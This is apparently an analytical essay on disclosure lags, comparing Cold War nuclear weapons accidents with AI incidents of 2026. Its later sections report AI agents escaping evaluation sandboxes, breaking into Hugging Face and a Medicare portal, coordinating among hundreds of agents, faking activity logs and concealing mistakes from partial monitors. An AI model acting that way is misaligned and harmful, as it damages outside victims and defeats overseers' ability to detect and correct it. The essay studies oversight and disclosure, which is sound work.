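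Several of these dates are judgment calls. Ralph Lapp was right about the Goldsboro switch in 1962, but he had no document to prove it, so counting only confirmed accounts would move the gravity date to 2013. The Lakenheath dates are those of Schlosser's book, though someone had presumably asked about the fire earlier, since two governments had denied it. For the *Ticonderoga*, gravity means that the bomb lay near Japan and had leaked, since nobody has shown that it came close to exploding. The late dates for Damascus concern Sandia's doubts about its older warheads, because the missile's explosion was obvious at once.

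On these dates, the fact lag averages about 14 years, the gravity lag 29 and the proof lag 38. Six well-known accidents are too few for the averages to mean much, but the differences between the accidents are informative. The fact of an accident came out at once when outsiders could see or hear about a fire or wreckage on American soil. It took years to come out when the accident happened at an overseas base, at sea or down a missile silo.

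### The warhead at the bottom of the silo

The silo accident happened near Vale, South Dakota, on December 5, 1964. Two airmen from Ellsworth Air Force Base had gone down to repair a security alarm on a Minuteman missile. One of them had to pull out a fuse, push it back and listen for a click. He used a screwdriver instead of a fuse puller, and when he pushed the fuse in for the third time, something exploded in the launch tube.

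According to AP's *Details of South Dakota nuclear-missile accident released* (2017), a short circuit had reached a retrorocket with faulty wiring. Retrorockets are small motors that push the missile away from its warhead in space. This one fired in the silo and blew off the missile's cone, which held a 1.2-megaton warhead. The cone hit the silo wall, bounced against the missile and fell about 75 feet to the concrete floor. *Minuteman IB Broken Arrow* (2016) reports that Airman Robert Hicks, who later went down to make the missile safe, found two shallow gouges in its second stage and was relieved that they had not reached the propellant.

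The laboratories were more worried about the warhead than Hicks was. Petersen's *Report of Minuteman Accident Involving a Mk 11 Re-entry Vehicle* (1965) describes the next few days from Sandia's side. The leader of the bomb disposal team was certain that the warhead's high explosive had broken up. Experts at the Livermore weapons laboratory doubted this, but they could judge only by telephone, with a copy of the same manual at each end of the line. They asked the Air Force not to move the warhead until one of them had seen it.

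The Air Force planned to lift the warhead out with a crane. Petersen wanted it insulated from the crane, because nobody knew what electric currents might be running through the ground. Rocket engineers then pointed out that a nylon cargo net could build up static in the cold, dry air. The team settled on a high-resistance grounding wire, which would let a charge drain away slowly. X-rays on December 11 showed that the explosive had not cracked and the core had kept its shape, but by then the warhead was already back at the base.

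Petersen concluded that an improper recovery "could have had serious consequences". He did not predict an explosion. The fall had torn away the warhead's batteries, and he saw no reason to suspect that any charge remained inside. He complained that the Air Force had never asked the designers for help and had been ready to recover the warhead alone. He recommended that the laboratories turn up at the first sign of trouble "whether requested or not".

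The Air Force easily kept the accident from the public. It issued no press release, and Petersen noted that the nearby communities did not show "even a mild interest". While Hicks, who was 20, was driving to the silo that night, a state trooper stopped his truck because its brakes were smoking, but Hicks did not mention where he was going.

The accident first came out in summaries the Air Force released in 1977, according to the marks on the U.S. Department of Defense list. The seven-sentence entry in the 1981 version covers the fall, the lost batteries and the safety devices, which "operated properly", but leaves out the screwdriver and the worry about the recovery. In 2017 the *Rapid City Journal* filled in much of the story from Hicks and from the Air Force's accident report, which it had obtained under FOIA. Schlosser's book had already covered the accident in 2013, so the gravity lag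 in the table may be four years too long.

Petersen's report came out in 2021, after the same Government Attic request that produced the fuller Goldsboro papers. Like one of those papers, it carries an Energy Department stamp from September 2014 confirming that it is unclassified. The department still deleted several passages about the warhead's condition.

### False warnings and a war scare

Some near-misses of the period involved no damaged weapon. On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, showed hundreds of incoming Soviet missiles. According to UPI (2019), the system had processed a drill as a real attack.

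The next year, on June 3, 1980, a faulty computer chip produced another false warning, and staff grew suspicious because the number of missiles on their screens jumped from 2 to 0 to 200, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980*. Three days later the computers generated almost the same data. A White House official noted that day in *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that some bomber crews had run to their planes and started the engines.

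Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter that the automated parts of the warning system might occasionally mislead. But he saw "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer data, according to Time. He was relying on people to catch the errors, and they caught all three. "No chance" is still a strong claim, because the flickering numbers made the June error easier to spot than a steady, plausible one would have been.

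The alarms can't have stayed secret for long, because the Soviet government reacted to them through diplomatic channels. The internal papers took more than 30 years to reach a wide audience. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) collected many of them, including Brown's memo.

The lag was similar for Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes how the Soviet military responded by moving nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would fire them. For a week, it also grounded all its aircraft except those gathering intelligence. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, decided not to raise the Western alert in turn.

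Before he retired, Perroots sent officials a letter protesting that the intelligence agencies had never dealt properly with the scare. His letter prompted an investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence work for the president. In 1990 the board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. It called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him what the Soviet moves might mean.

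The reporter Don Oberdorfer revealed in a 1991 book that the board's report existed. The National Security Archive requested the report in 2004 and received it in October 2015, 32 years after the exercise. An appeals panel that can overrule agencies on classification helped it get the report.

People still disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war. In 1984 the intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. A 2017 entry in the National Security Archive's *Able Archer 83 Project Postings* takes its title from the claim that the episode was "less frightening than many have claimed". The board's view deserves more weight than the 1984 estimate, because the board could see all the American intelligence files and had six more years of evidence. But the board inferred Soviet fears from Soviet behavior, and readers can't fully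 check that inference while almost all the intercepted communications remain blacked out.

### Two accidents since 2000

On August 29 and 30, 2007, the Air Force flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot, North Dakota, to Barksdale, Louisiana, without realizing that the warheads were real. The missiles sat unguarded for hours, and senior officers eventually lost their jobs over the incident. The public learned of it about a week later, after a leak to the newspaper *Military Times*.

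In 2014 three airmen were working on a Minuteman III in a Colorado silo when an accident did $1.8 million worth of damage to the missile. Adjusted for inflation, that is about what the South Dakota accident cost. The Associated Press reported the accident about two years later, in 2016, after persistent requests for information, but got few details. Outsiders still don't know enough to say whether it was an expensive nuisance or something worse.

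### Which route supplied what

The public learned of accidents fastest from wreckage, but wreckage was a poor guide to how serious an accident was, because nothing people could see at Goldsboro or Damascus showed what had happened to the weapons' safety parts.

The government's own lists came next, disclosing that the accidents at Ellsworth and on the *Ticonderoga* had happened. Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013) points out that the public first heard of some accidents from the 1981 list. This supports the official view, because hardly anyone outside the government could have known if the lists had left out those two accidents. But the Defense Department does not seem to have volunteered how serious the accident was in any of the six cases in the table.

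Foreign governments could help bring out the facts or help hide them. Denmark, which banned nuclear weapons on or over its territory, protested strongly after the Thule crash in Greenland, and large demonstrations followed, according to the Center for Defense Information. Spain preferred to say little about Palomares, and Britain denied the Lakenheath fire. Once Greenpeace had shown how near the *Ticonderoga* bomb was to Japan, the United States owed Japan an explanation, which is how Japan learned that the bomb had broken up. Washington could also withhold information from its allies. The State Department asked for a version of the 1984 estimate to share with NATO, and that version left out Able Archer, although the allies had taken part in the exercise.

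Even loud protest does not bring out all the facts. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland, Part I* (2025), published 57 years after the crash, contains documents on the decisions behind an earlier secret American deployment on the island.

Leaks were fast and could reveal both a problem and how serious it was. The Minot story and the 1990 reports that the Pentagon meant to keep its suspect missiles on alert both came from leaks. A leak requires someone who knows about the problem, thinks it matters and will risk a career over it. No such person seems to have talked to the press about the Ellsworth accident in 1964.

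Congress mostly got people to take the accidents more seriously. Senators did not discover the Grand Forks fire, but they could make Roger Batzel, the head of a weapons laboratory, answer questions about it, which no reporter could do.

FOIA requests produced most of the proof, but they rarely turned up an unknown accident, because a requester usually has to know what to ask for. The main exception is the Lakenheath fire. Schlosser had asked for the military's general record of accidents, and the fire was one of many entries. Even a request about a known incident can fail. When The Black Vault asked several agencies about the false warning of June 1980, most denied having documents.

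Retired insiders explained how bad things had been and why, sometimes decades before the documents came out. Without Perroots's letter, the advisory board would probably never have studied the war scare. But even insiders with good motives can misremember. Hicks remembered proposing the cargo net to a colonel, who replied that he would ask if he wanted an airman's opinion. Petersen credited the decision to use the net to N. D. Benedict of Livermore. Hicks also remembered making the missile's motors safe on the first night, while in Petersen's account a bomb disposal team went in to do this the following evening. Petersen's written account isn't necessarily right, because he reached South Dakota only that afternoon and may not have heard what Hicks had already done.

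A more famous story has the same problem. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, wrote in his memoir that an aide, William Odom, woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes the passage. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski. Odom's notes, published in 2020, raise doubts about whether the call happened that way, and Brzezinski may have merged two alarms into one. The false warnings did happen, but anyone who uses the phone call to judge how serious they were is relying on a secondhand memory.

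On balance, the way the facts came out fits the critics' account of disclosure better than the official one. Officials did publish some facts they could have withheld, but other people nearly always revealed how serious the accidents were, often long after an enemy could have used the information. By 2013, nobody could have sabotaged the American arsenal by knowing which switch had kept a bomb from detonating in 1961. Officials could answer that details of old safety circuits might still help someone build a weapon or set off a stolen one. That could justify removing a wiring diagram, but not leaving the switch out of the public summary.

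### Why recent accidents seem to come out faster

The facts came out after a week for Minot, two years for the Colorado accident, and 13 years for Ellsworth. Researchers can measure a lag only after it has ended, so any recent accident they know about must have come out quickly. The short lags for recent accidents therefore don't show that the government has become more open.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that four near-misses happened in 1960, four in 2000 and four in 2015. In each group, one comes out after 5 years, one after 20, one after 40 and one after 80. The true average is the same for every group:

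(5 + 20 + 40 + 80) / 4 ≈ 36 years.

A researcher who looks at the record in 2026 finds something else.

| Year of the near-misses | Lags that have ended by 2026 | Average of those lags | Still secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 5, 20 and 40 years | 22 years | 1 |
| 2000 | 5 and 20 years | 12.5 years | 2 |
| 2015 | 5 years | 5 years | 3 |

The average delay before the facts came out seems to have fallen from 22 years to 5, although the government's behavior hasn't changed. The six known cases together average 16 years, less than half the true figure.

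A fairer test would compare the share of each group's near-misses that came out within five years. In the example, that share is one in four for every group, which correctly shows no change. But calculating it requires the total number of near-misses, including the secret ones, which only people inside the government could count. Even they might miss some if crews didn't report everything.

At least one lag can't be included in an average because it hasn't ended. The 1981 list has an entry for the spring of 1968 with no details, and 58 years later they still haven't come out. There may be other cases that nobody can confirm. In a comment on Unredacted's post, Robert Hopkins described a B-47 that crashed in Ontario in November 1956, during an exercise in which half of the 72 bombers carried nuclear weapons or parts of them. Official records don't mention any aboard this one, but according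 to Hopkins, the pilot who located the wreck said that his orders were to find the aircraft "and the weapons on board." If that is right, the crash was a nuclear weapons accident that no official list includes, but no released document settles whether it was.

The choice of these six accidents could also bias the table in the opposite direction. Goldsboro is famous partly because its documents came out so late, and historians would be less likely to study an accident whose whole story emerged in a week. Choosing well-known cases may therefore make the lags look longer than usual. Nobody can say which of the two biases is larger. The table is good evidence that the seriousness of an accident can stay hidden for half a century, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

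### What is still secret

If the entry for spring 1968 is about the submarine USS *Scorpion*, the public knew almost everything except the nuclear part. The Navy announced on October 30, 1968, that a research ship had found the wreck, according to HistoryNet, though the 1,800-plus-page first report of its court of inquiry was top secret at the time. The U.S. Naval Institute says the order that sent the submarine toward a group of Soviet warships two days before it sank is still classified.

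A fact can stay classified long after outsiders may have worked it out. The 1981 list gives the location of every 1958 accident except one, in which a B-47 burned for seven hours at an "overseas base". Also in 1981, the Center for Defense Information suggested that the base was Sidi Slimane, in Morocco. An April 2013 entry in the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Vault Project Postings* reports that the Atomic Energy Act still prevented the government from declassifying the site of a 1958 Broken Arrow. This must be the same accident if the 1981 list is complete for that year.

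The cuts in Stevens's history of weapon safety, a report whose classification the Energy Department had raised to Secret, are also hard to explain. According to the National Security Archive, much of the section on Goldsboro is blacked out in the version released in 2022, even though the department had released Sandia's own detailed Goldsboro reports a year earlier. The deleted passages may contain something that those reports don't. The Archive has appealed. The released version also lists the titles of more than 200 reports, many of them still classified. Stevens mentions, without explaining, that by 1975 the government's nuclear emergency team had made "two real-life partial responses".

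Secrecy has increased around nuclear weapons inspections. For decades the Air Force published the results, including whether a unit had passed. The grades became classified when the Joint Chiefs revised their instructions in March 2017, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAF Upgrades Secrecy of Nuclear Weapons Inspections*. Units can't even mention a good result in an award citation. An Air Force spokesman said the change was meant to avoid revealing vulnerabilities to an adversary. Hans Kristensen, who studies nuclear forces at the federation, replied that nobody had reported any harm from decades of publication, and that the change "sure looks handy" for hiding failures.

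Classifying the passes as well as the failures makes some sense, because if the Air Force published only good grades, everyone could tell which units had failed. But a failed inspection is one of the few warnings the public could get before an accident. Kristensen made a strong point that the results had long been published without harm, and the spokesman did not answer it in his brief explanation.

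Published documents can also be withdrawn. The National Security Archive recounts that when it sued for the letter Perroots wrote about Able Archer, the Defense Intelligence Agency told the court it had lost the letter. State Department historians had meanwhile found a copy in the CIA's files, and they published it in February 2021 in the department's official history of American foreign policy. The volume disappeared from the department's website in 2022 and returned in January 2025 without its 15 pages on Able Archer, according to The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*. While the volume was offline, a federal appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release its own copy of the letter. The lower court judge had reasoned that the CIA "was not properly involved" when the historians published it.

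The deletion came too late to keep the letter secret, because readers had already had time to save it. In November 2025 the National Security Archive reposted the missing pages in *The Censored History of Able Archer 83*.

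## Military and company AI incidents of 2026: how soon the public learned

The public learned of several AI incidents of 2026 within days or months, much sooner than it learned how serious most of the nuclear accidents had been. The incident most like a near-miss in a secret program was an American military operation that almost went ahead in the spring because of a false intelligence report. CNN revealed it on September 18 in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

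### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the US war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, which directs American special forces in the Pacific, asked an AI chatbot about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes CNN, the chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command.

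Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept and board the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

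The chatbot only gave a wrong answer; people passed it on, believed it and sent up aircraft. The nearest nuclear precedents are the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, which staff also caught in time. But readers had less reason to suspect the report about the ship, because it was formatted like any other, whereas the flickering numbers of June 1980 looked wrong.

CNN cited four anonymous sources, who did not all confirm every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints the relevant passage. All four described the plan to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and a third source said military planes were in the air. Only one said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war."

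The claim about a war is the weakest part of the story. A war would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force, and neither government to back down. A diplomatic crisis seems more likely. There is better evidence that the boarding nearly happened, because several people described it, though they may all have been repeating the same internal account.

Why officials took a second look also matters. If they always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the check was a dependable safeguard, but if someone just happened to have doubts, the outcome was partly luck. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that there were no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. That makes luck more plausible, though this command could still have had its own routine check.

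The story changed within a day. CNN reported that officials discovered AI had generated the report when they examined the analyst's work, but The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* attributes the discovery to the analyst. The Jerusalem Post article also mentions that CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

### What officials have confirmed

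The Pentagon and the special operations command declined to comment. No official confirmation seems to have followed by early December, and no document has come out, so the proof lag continues. The public learned of the event and its apparent seriousness on the same day, three to six months later, depending on when in the spring it happened.

Within four days of CNN's report, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had asked for an investigation. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, asking that inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, have unrestricted access to the facts. They also asked whether other significant failures in AI-assisted targeting had gone undisclosed.

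The letter does not confirm the failures, because the senators cited "a public report" and IANS pointed out that nothing they released independently established them. Warner and Reed are the senior Democrats on the Senate committees that oversee intelligence and the armed forces. If they were relying on the press, the military may not have told those committees about the close call. But they might have cited press reports because they had received a classified briefing that they could not mention.

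The senators' other example shows how people can overestimate AI's role in an incident. In late February an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people. Many critics immediately suspected AI. By March 18, Albergotti (2026) had reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators later found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that its systems did not share information. In September the senators were still citing reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data. These accounts could all be true if people failed to update the platform's data. The public learned of the strike almost at once, but its cause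 was still in dispute more than six months later.

The close call came a few months after Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. According to a memo quoted by CNN, the strategy would give AI models to three million civilian and military personnel "at all classification levels." The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October that the Pentagon office supposed to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Better staffing might not have stopped one analyst from trusting a chatbot. Still, the staffing figure took about eight months to come out, longer than the close call did, even though the figure was unclassified.

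### Incidents at companies and public bodies

The other incidents involve AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Unlike the chatbot in the military case, these agents took harmful or unauthorized steps that no person had told them to take.

The best-documented incident is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, carried it out between July 10 and 12 during a cybersecurity evaluation (Lemieux and Abouzeid, *Deviant Machines*, 2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, when it still didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. In August METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the agents' behavior. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated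 with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

The public learned of the break-in within a week and of its scale within about seven weeks. But a team at OpenAI had noticed problematic behavior as early as late May, at least seven weeks before the public learned of it, and the company's response was inadequate. The victim went public before OpenAI did, though OpenAI might eventually have disclosed those first signs anyway, since it has published other cases.

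In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable."

OpenAI has also published cases on its own initiative. By October 16 it had described 19 in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These disclosures are the best evidence in the group that a developer will sometimes reveal embarrassing facts about its own systems. OpenAI warned that its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs."

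The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran tests from July 25 to 28 in which agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions that affected people outside the institute. Two outsiders who came across the agents' work prevented any harm. The institute's account of the tests was available in time for Lemieux and Abouzeid, who followed disclosures until the end of September, to use it. The institute published a further investigation in October.

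Its account includes the number of times nothing went wrong, which most records of nuclear and AI accidents omit. The unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and the developers' cybersecurity safeguards were off. Still, the total lets readers calculate a rate, which they cannot do for OpenAI's 19 cases or the military's errors with chatbots.

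### What was still missing after disclosure

A company can disclose a problem and still leave out the details that show how serious it is. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

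People who read only the public version would therefore have had too favorable a view of the monitoring. The 1981 summary of the Goldsboro accident similarly misled its readers by leaving out the switch. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing a gap in monitoring could help someone exploit it. But METR was free to tell the public within months which way the hidden evidence pointed, while Sandia's critics wrote their doubts into classified histories.

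Anthropic had also shared non-public material with METR for an earlier review of a February report, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. In both reviews METR depended on the company's cooperation, so it may not know what it was not shown.

Sometimes the developer does not know about every incident either. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. A later review found a fourth that the first search of the records had missed. In July the company thought the incidents had more to do with the test setup than with the models, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward believing this.

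Outsiders have also found cases. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, studied public web records and found three occasions between May 25 and June 21 when AI agents tried and failed to get into the systems of public data providers. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Transluce traced the same pattern back to March 6.

These discoveries suggest that an AI developer may not notice an incident until long after it has happened. When a bomber caught fire, its crew usually knew at once that something was wrong. During the training of one OpenAI model, a monitor that covered 20 percent of the samples took six weeks to detect the model leaving itself instructions to conceal mistakes.

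Partial monitoring of this kind is much better at finding habits than single events. Suppose that a monitor reads a random fifth of the samples and recognizes every problem it reads. It will still miss a one-off event 80 percent of the time. If the same problem occurs in ten samples, the chance of missing all ten is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11.

A near-miss that happens only once could easily leave no trace in the developer's own statistics, however honest the developer is about publishing them.

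Companies' public filings rarely disclose AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents in public databases with what the companies involved had told American securities regulators. Of the 1,901 incidents that could be matched to filings from before and after the event, the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent. Much of this silence is legal, because the filings only have to cover risks that would matter to investors. For 67 percent of system failures, the category that covers errors and attacks, the companies had warned in general terms about the kind of risk involved.

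Allmendinger and colleagues could only study incidents that had already reached a public database, so the 2 percent figure does not show that the public learns about all other incidents from journalists or victims. Nobody knows how many incidents never reach a database. Some official reports will not help the public find out, since the European Union's rules send reports of serious incidents only to the authorities.

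### How the lags compare

The table gives the time from each event to its first public disclosure, as closely as the published dates allow.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Lag | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report about a Chinese ship | Spring | September 18 | Three to six months | Anonymous sources, through CNN |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 10–12 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Less than a week; nine days or more for OpenAI's role | The victim, then OpenAI |
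| Breach of the Medicare portal | June | By November; the government in September | At most six months | Unclear |
| Most of OpenAI's 19 cases | May or June | By October 16 | Less than six months | OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | July 25–28 | By the end of September | About two months at most | The institute |

All five lags are under about six months, but the table includes only 2026 incidents that were public by the end of that year, so none of the lags could have been very long. The table shows that fast disclosure is possible, but not how often it happens.

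The public learned soonest about the incident in which an outside victim noticed the damage and was free to talk about it. In the British tests, the evaluator published its own results, and OpenAI chose to publish most of the cases in the fourth row. Nearly all of these incidents took place at organizations that were allowed to discuss them. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in within weeks partly because both the company that caused it and the victim had acknowledged it.

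The incident with the Chinese ship involved no such outsider. Nobody boarded the ship, so its crew presumably never knew they had been in danger, and the analyst's report was an internal military document. The public learned of the close call only because people who knew about it talked to reporters. Those people also said similar errors had happened before, but the earlier ones don't seem to have become public in any detail.

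## Whether a serious near-miss in a secret AI program would come out sooner

An AI program can be secret because a company keeps its unreleased models and internal tests to itself, or because a government classifies what it does with a model. In the United States the two kinds of secrecy now overlap. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon runs commercial models inside its classified systems and is spreading the work over several suppliers. People inside and outside government may therefore each know part of what went wrong in a near-miss.

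### Why it might come out sooner

No government controls advanced AI the way the United States controlled its bombs. In February 2026 more than 60 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and national security met in Washington to compare the two technologies. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), several of them argued that the US government is not the main builder of advanced AI and can't rely on "centralized secrecy" to manage it. In 1961 nearly everyone who understood why the Goldsboro bomb had not exploded worked for the government or its contractors under a clearance, but most people who understand a commercial AI model do not.

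A company can also argue with the government in public. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, declared the company a supply chain risk and began replacing its models, and the two sides went to court. The dispute was about terms of use, not an accident, and other suppliers may have concluded that arguing with the Pentagon could lose them business. But Sandia's engineers never had a comparable way to argue their case publicly.

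AI failures can affect people who have no duty to keep the developer's secrets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July break-in without help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, Lemieux and Abouzeid report. Hugging Face's engineers could read their own logs, whereas the farmer whose field the Goldsboro bomb hit could see a parachute but had no way to inspect the arming switch.

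Logs may also be better evidence than anything Sandia had. The OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days, and investigators could read them. If such a record survives, the public could learn how serious an incident was and see the proof at about the same time, instead of decades apart. This is an inference from a few incidents, nearly all at organizations that were free to discuss them.

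### Why it might come out later, or never

In a paper for the Washington meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment warned that news of a major AI breakthrough might not spread at once. He recalled that American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test from radioactive particles in the air, but analysts still disagreed about what had produced them. He was writing about successes, but his warning seems to apply even more to failures. If a model almost caused a disaster on a network with no internet connection, the near-miss would leave no crater or anything else that a neighbor or a foreign aircraft could detect.

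People inside the program might not recognize the near-miss either. Participants in Washington said that policymakers often don't understand the models well, while developers don't understand nuclear operations or crisis decisions. An officer who sees a wrong answer might not know that the model tends to make that mistake, and an engineer reading the log might not know that aircraft took off because of it.

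Digital evidence is also easy to lose. The broken Goldsboro switches were still there for Sandia to take apart afterwards, but a company may erase its logs on a schedule. Mission Local reported that the agents in the Hugging Face case faked parts of their activity logs. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalizing a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. A developer that reacts to a near-miss by training the model to stop writing down bad plans could therefore have less evidence the next time.

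### Keeping the details secret but telling the engineers

Some people would accept less publicity if the right insiders always heard the facts. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetches software, and publishing the details before the flaw was fixed could have helped human attackers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on the most advanced models, closes incident reports to the public for a similar reason, stating that such reports could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident."

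This is a sensible rule for technical details, but it works only if the facts reach the engineers. The armed services did not always tell Sandia about accidents, even though it was a single laboratory with cleared staff. The engineers who could learn from an AI near-miss work for competing companies, and many have no clearance. If one company's model fails in a classified system, its competitors' models may have the same weakness, and someone would have to decide whether to warn those companies.

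The Federation of American Scientists suggested channels for the government, developers, national laboratories, military operators and outside experts to share incident reports. It also thought classified and isolated systems might need new arrangements for secure collaboration. It offered these as options for discussion, not as consensus recommendations.

Telling overseers may not be enough, since senators heard in secret about the plutonium danger at Grand Forks two years before the missiles came off alert. The argument for secrecy also weakens once the flaw is fixed. A reasonable case for secrecy would still set a date for publishing how serious the incident was, even if the method stayed secret longer.

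### Damage and foreign governments

Wreckage revealed nuclear accidents fastest, and the nearest AI equivalent is damage to a computer that someone else owns. Such damage should be good at exposing mistakes by agents with internet access, though not always quickly. Mission Local notes that Reuters didn't link OpenAI to the May hijacking of a German website until months later. Such damage would hardly ever expose a chatbot's mistake that goes into a classified report.

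Foreign governments are less dependable sources of disclosure. A government whose systems were attacked might protest, as Denmark did after the Thule crash, but it would first have to find out who was responsible. If it identified an American military system, it might stay quiet to protect its detection methods, or it might take the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's agents did, people would probably call it cyber-espionage. China could not have protested about the ship that American forces nearly boarded, because it presumably knew nothing about the plan.

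### Leaks and the people who could leak

The size of AI companies is a weaker argument for fast disclosure than it looks, because only people who know about a near-miss can reveal it. Suppose that *n* people understand what happened and that each has the same independent chance *q* of telling the press in a given year. The chance that at least one of them talks within the year is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

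The figures below are invented, but they show how much depends on who knows.

| People who understand the event | Chance that each talks in a year | Chance of a leak within a year | Time until a leak is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 percent | 87 percent | About 4 months |
| 5 | 2 percent | 10 percent | About 7 years |
| 20 | 0.1 percent | 2 percent | About 35 years |

The first row could describe a company where a whole department saw the incident. The second could describe a company that may employ thousands but has only a handful of people who can interpret the log. The third row is a guess at a classified program, and its lag is close to 29 years, the average time the public waited to learn how serious six nuclear accidents had been.

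The story of the Chinese ship doesn't fit the third row well, because at least four people described it to CNN within months. But a plan to board a ship involves a long chain of command, and many people in it would have understood what had nearly happened. A fault that two technicians notice and correct might stay secret much longer.

Federal employees with clearances can take certain classified concerns to an inspector general or, under some conditions, to the congressional intelligence committees, and the law forbids reprisals for doing so. It does not protect them if they give classified information to a reporter. The statute for intelligence employees also excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and an agency could try to describe a dispute over acceptable risk that way. Much of the argument between Sandia and the Pentagon in the 1970s was about acceptable risk.

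California's new whistleblower protections at AI companies cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer without those duties who comes across a near-miss has to rely on the state's older whistleblower law. The new rules protect reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.

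### What Congress learned from the stealth bomber

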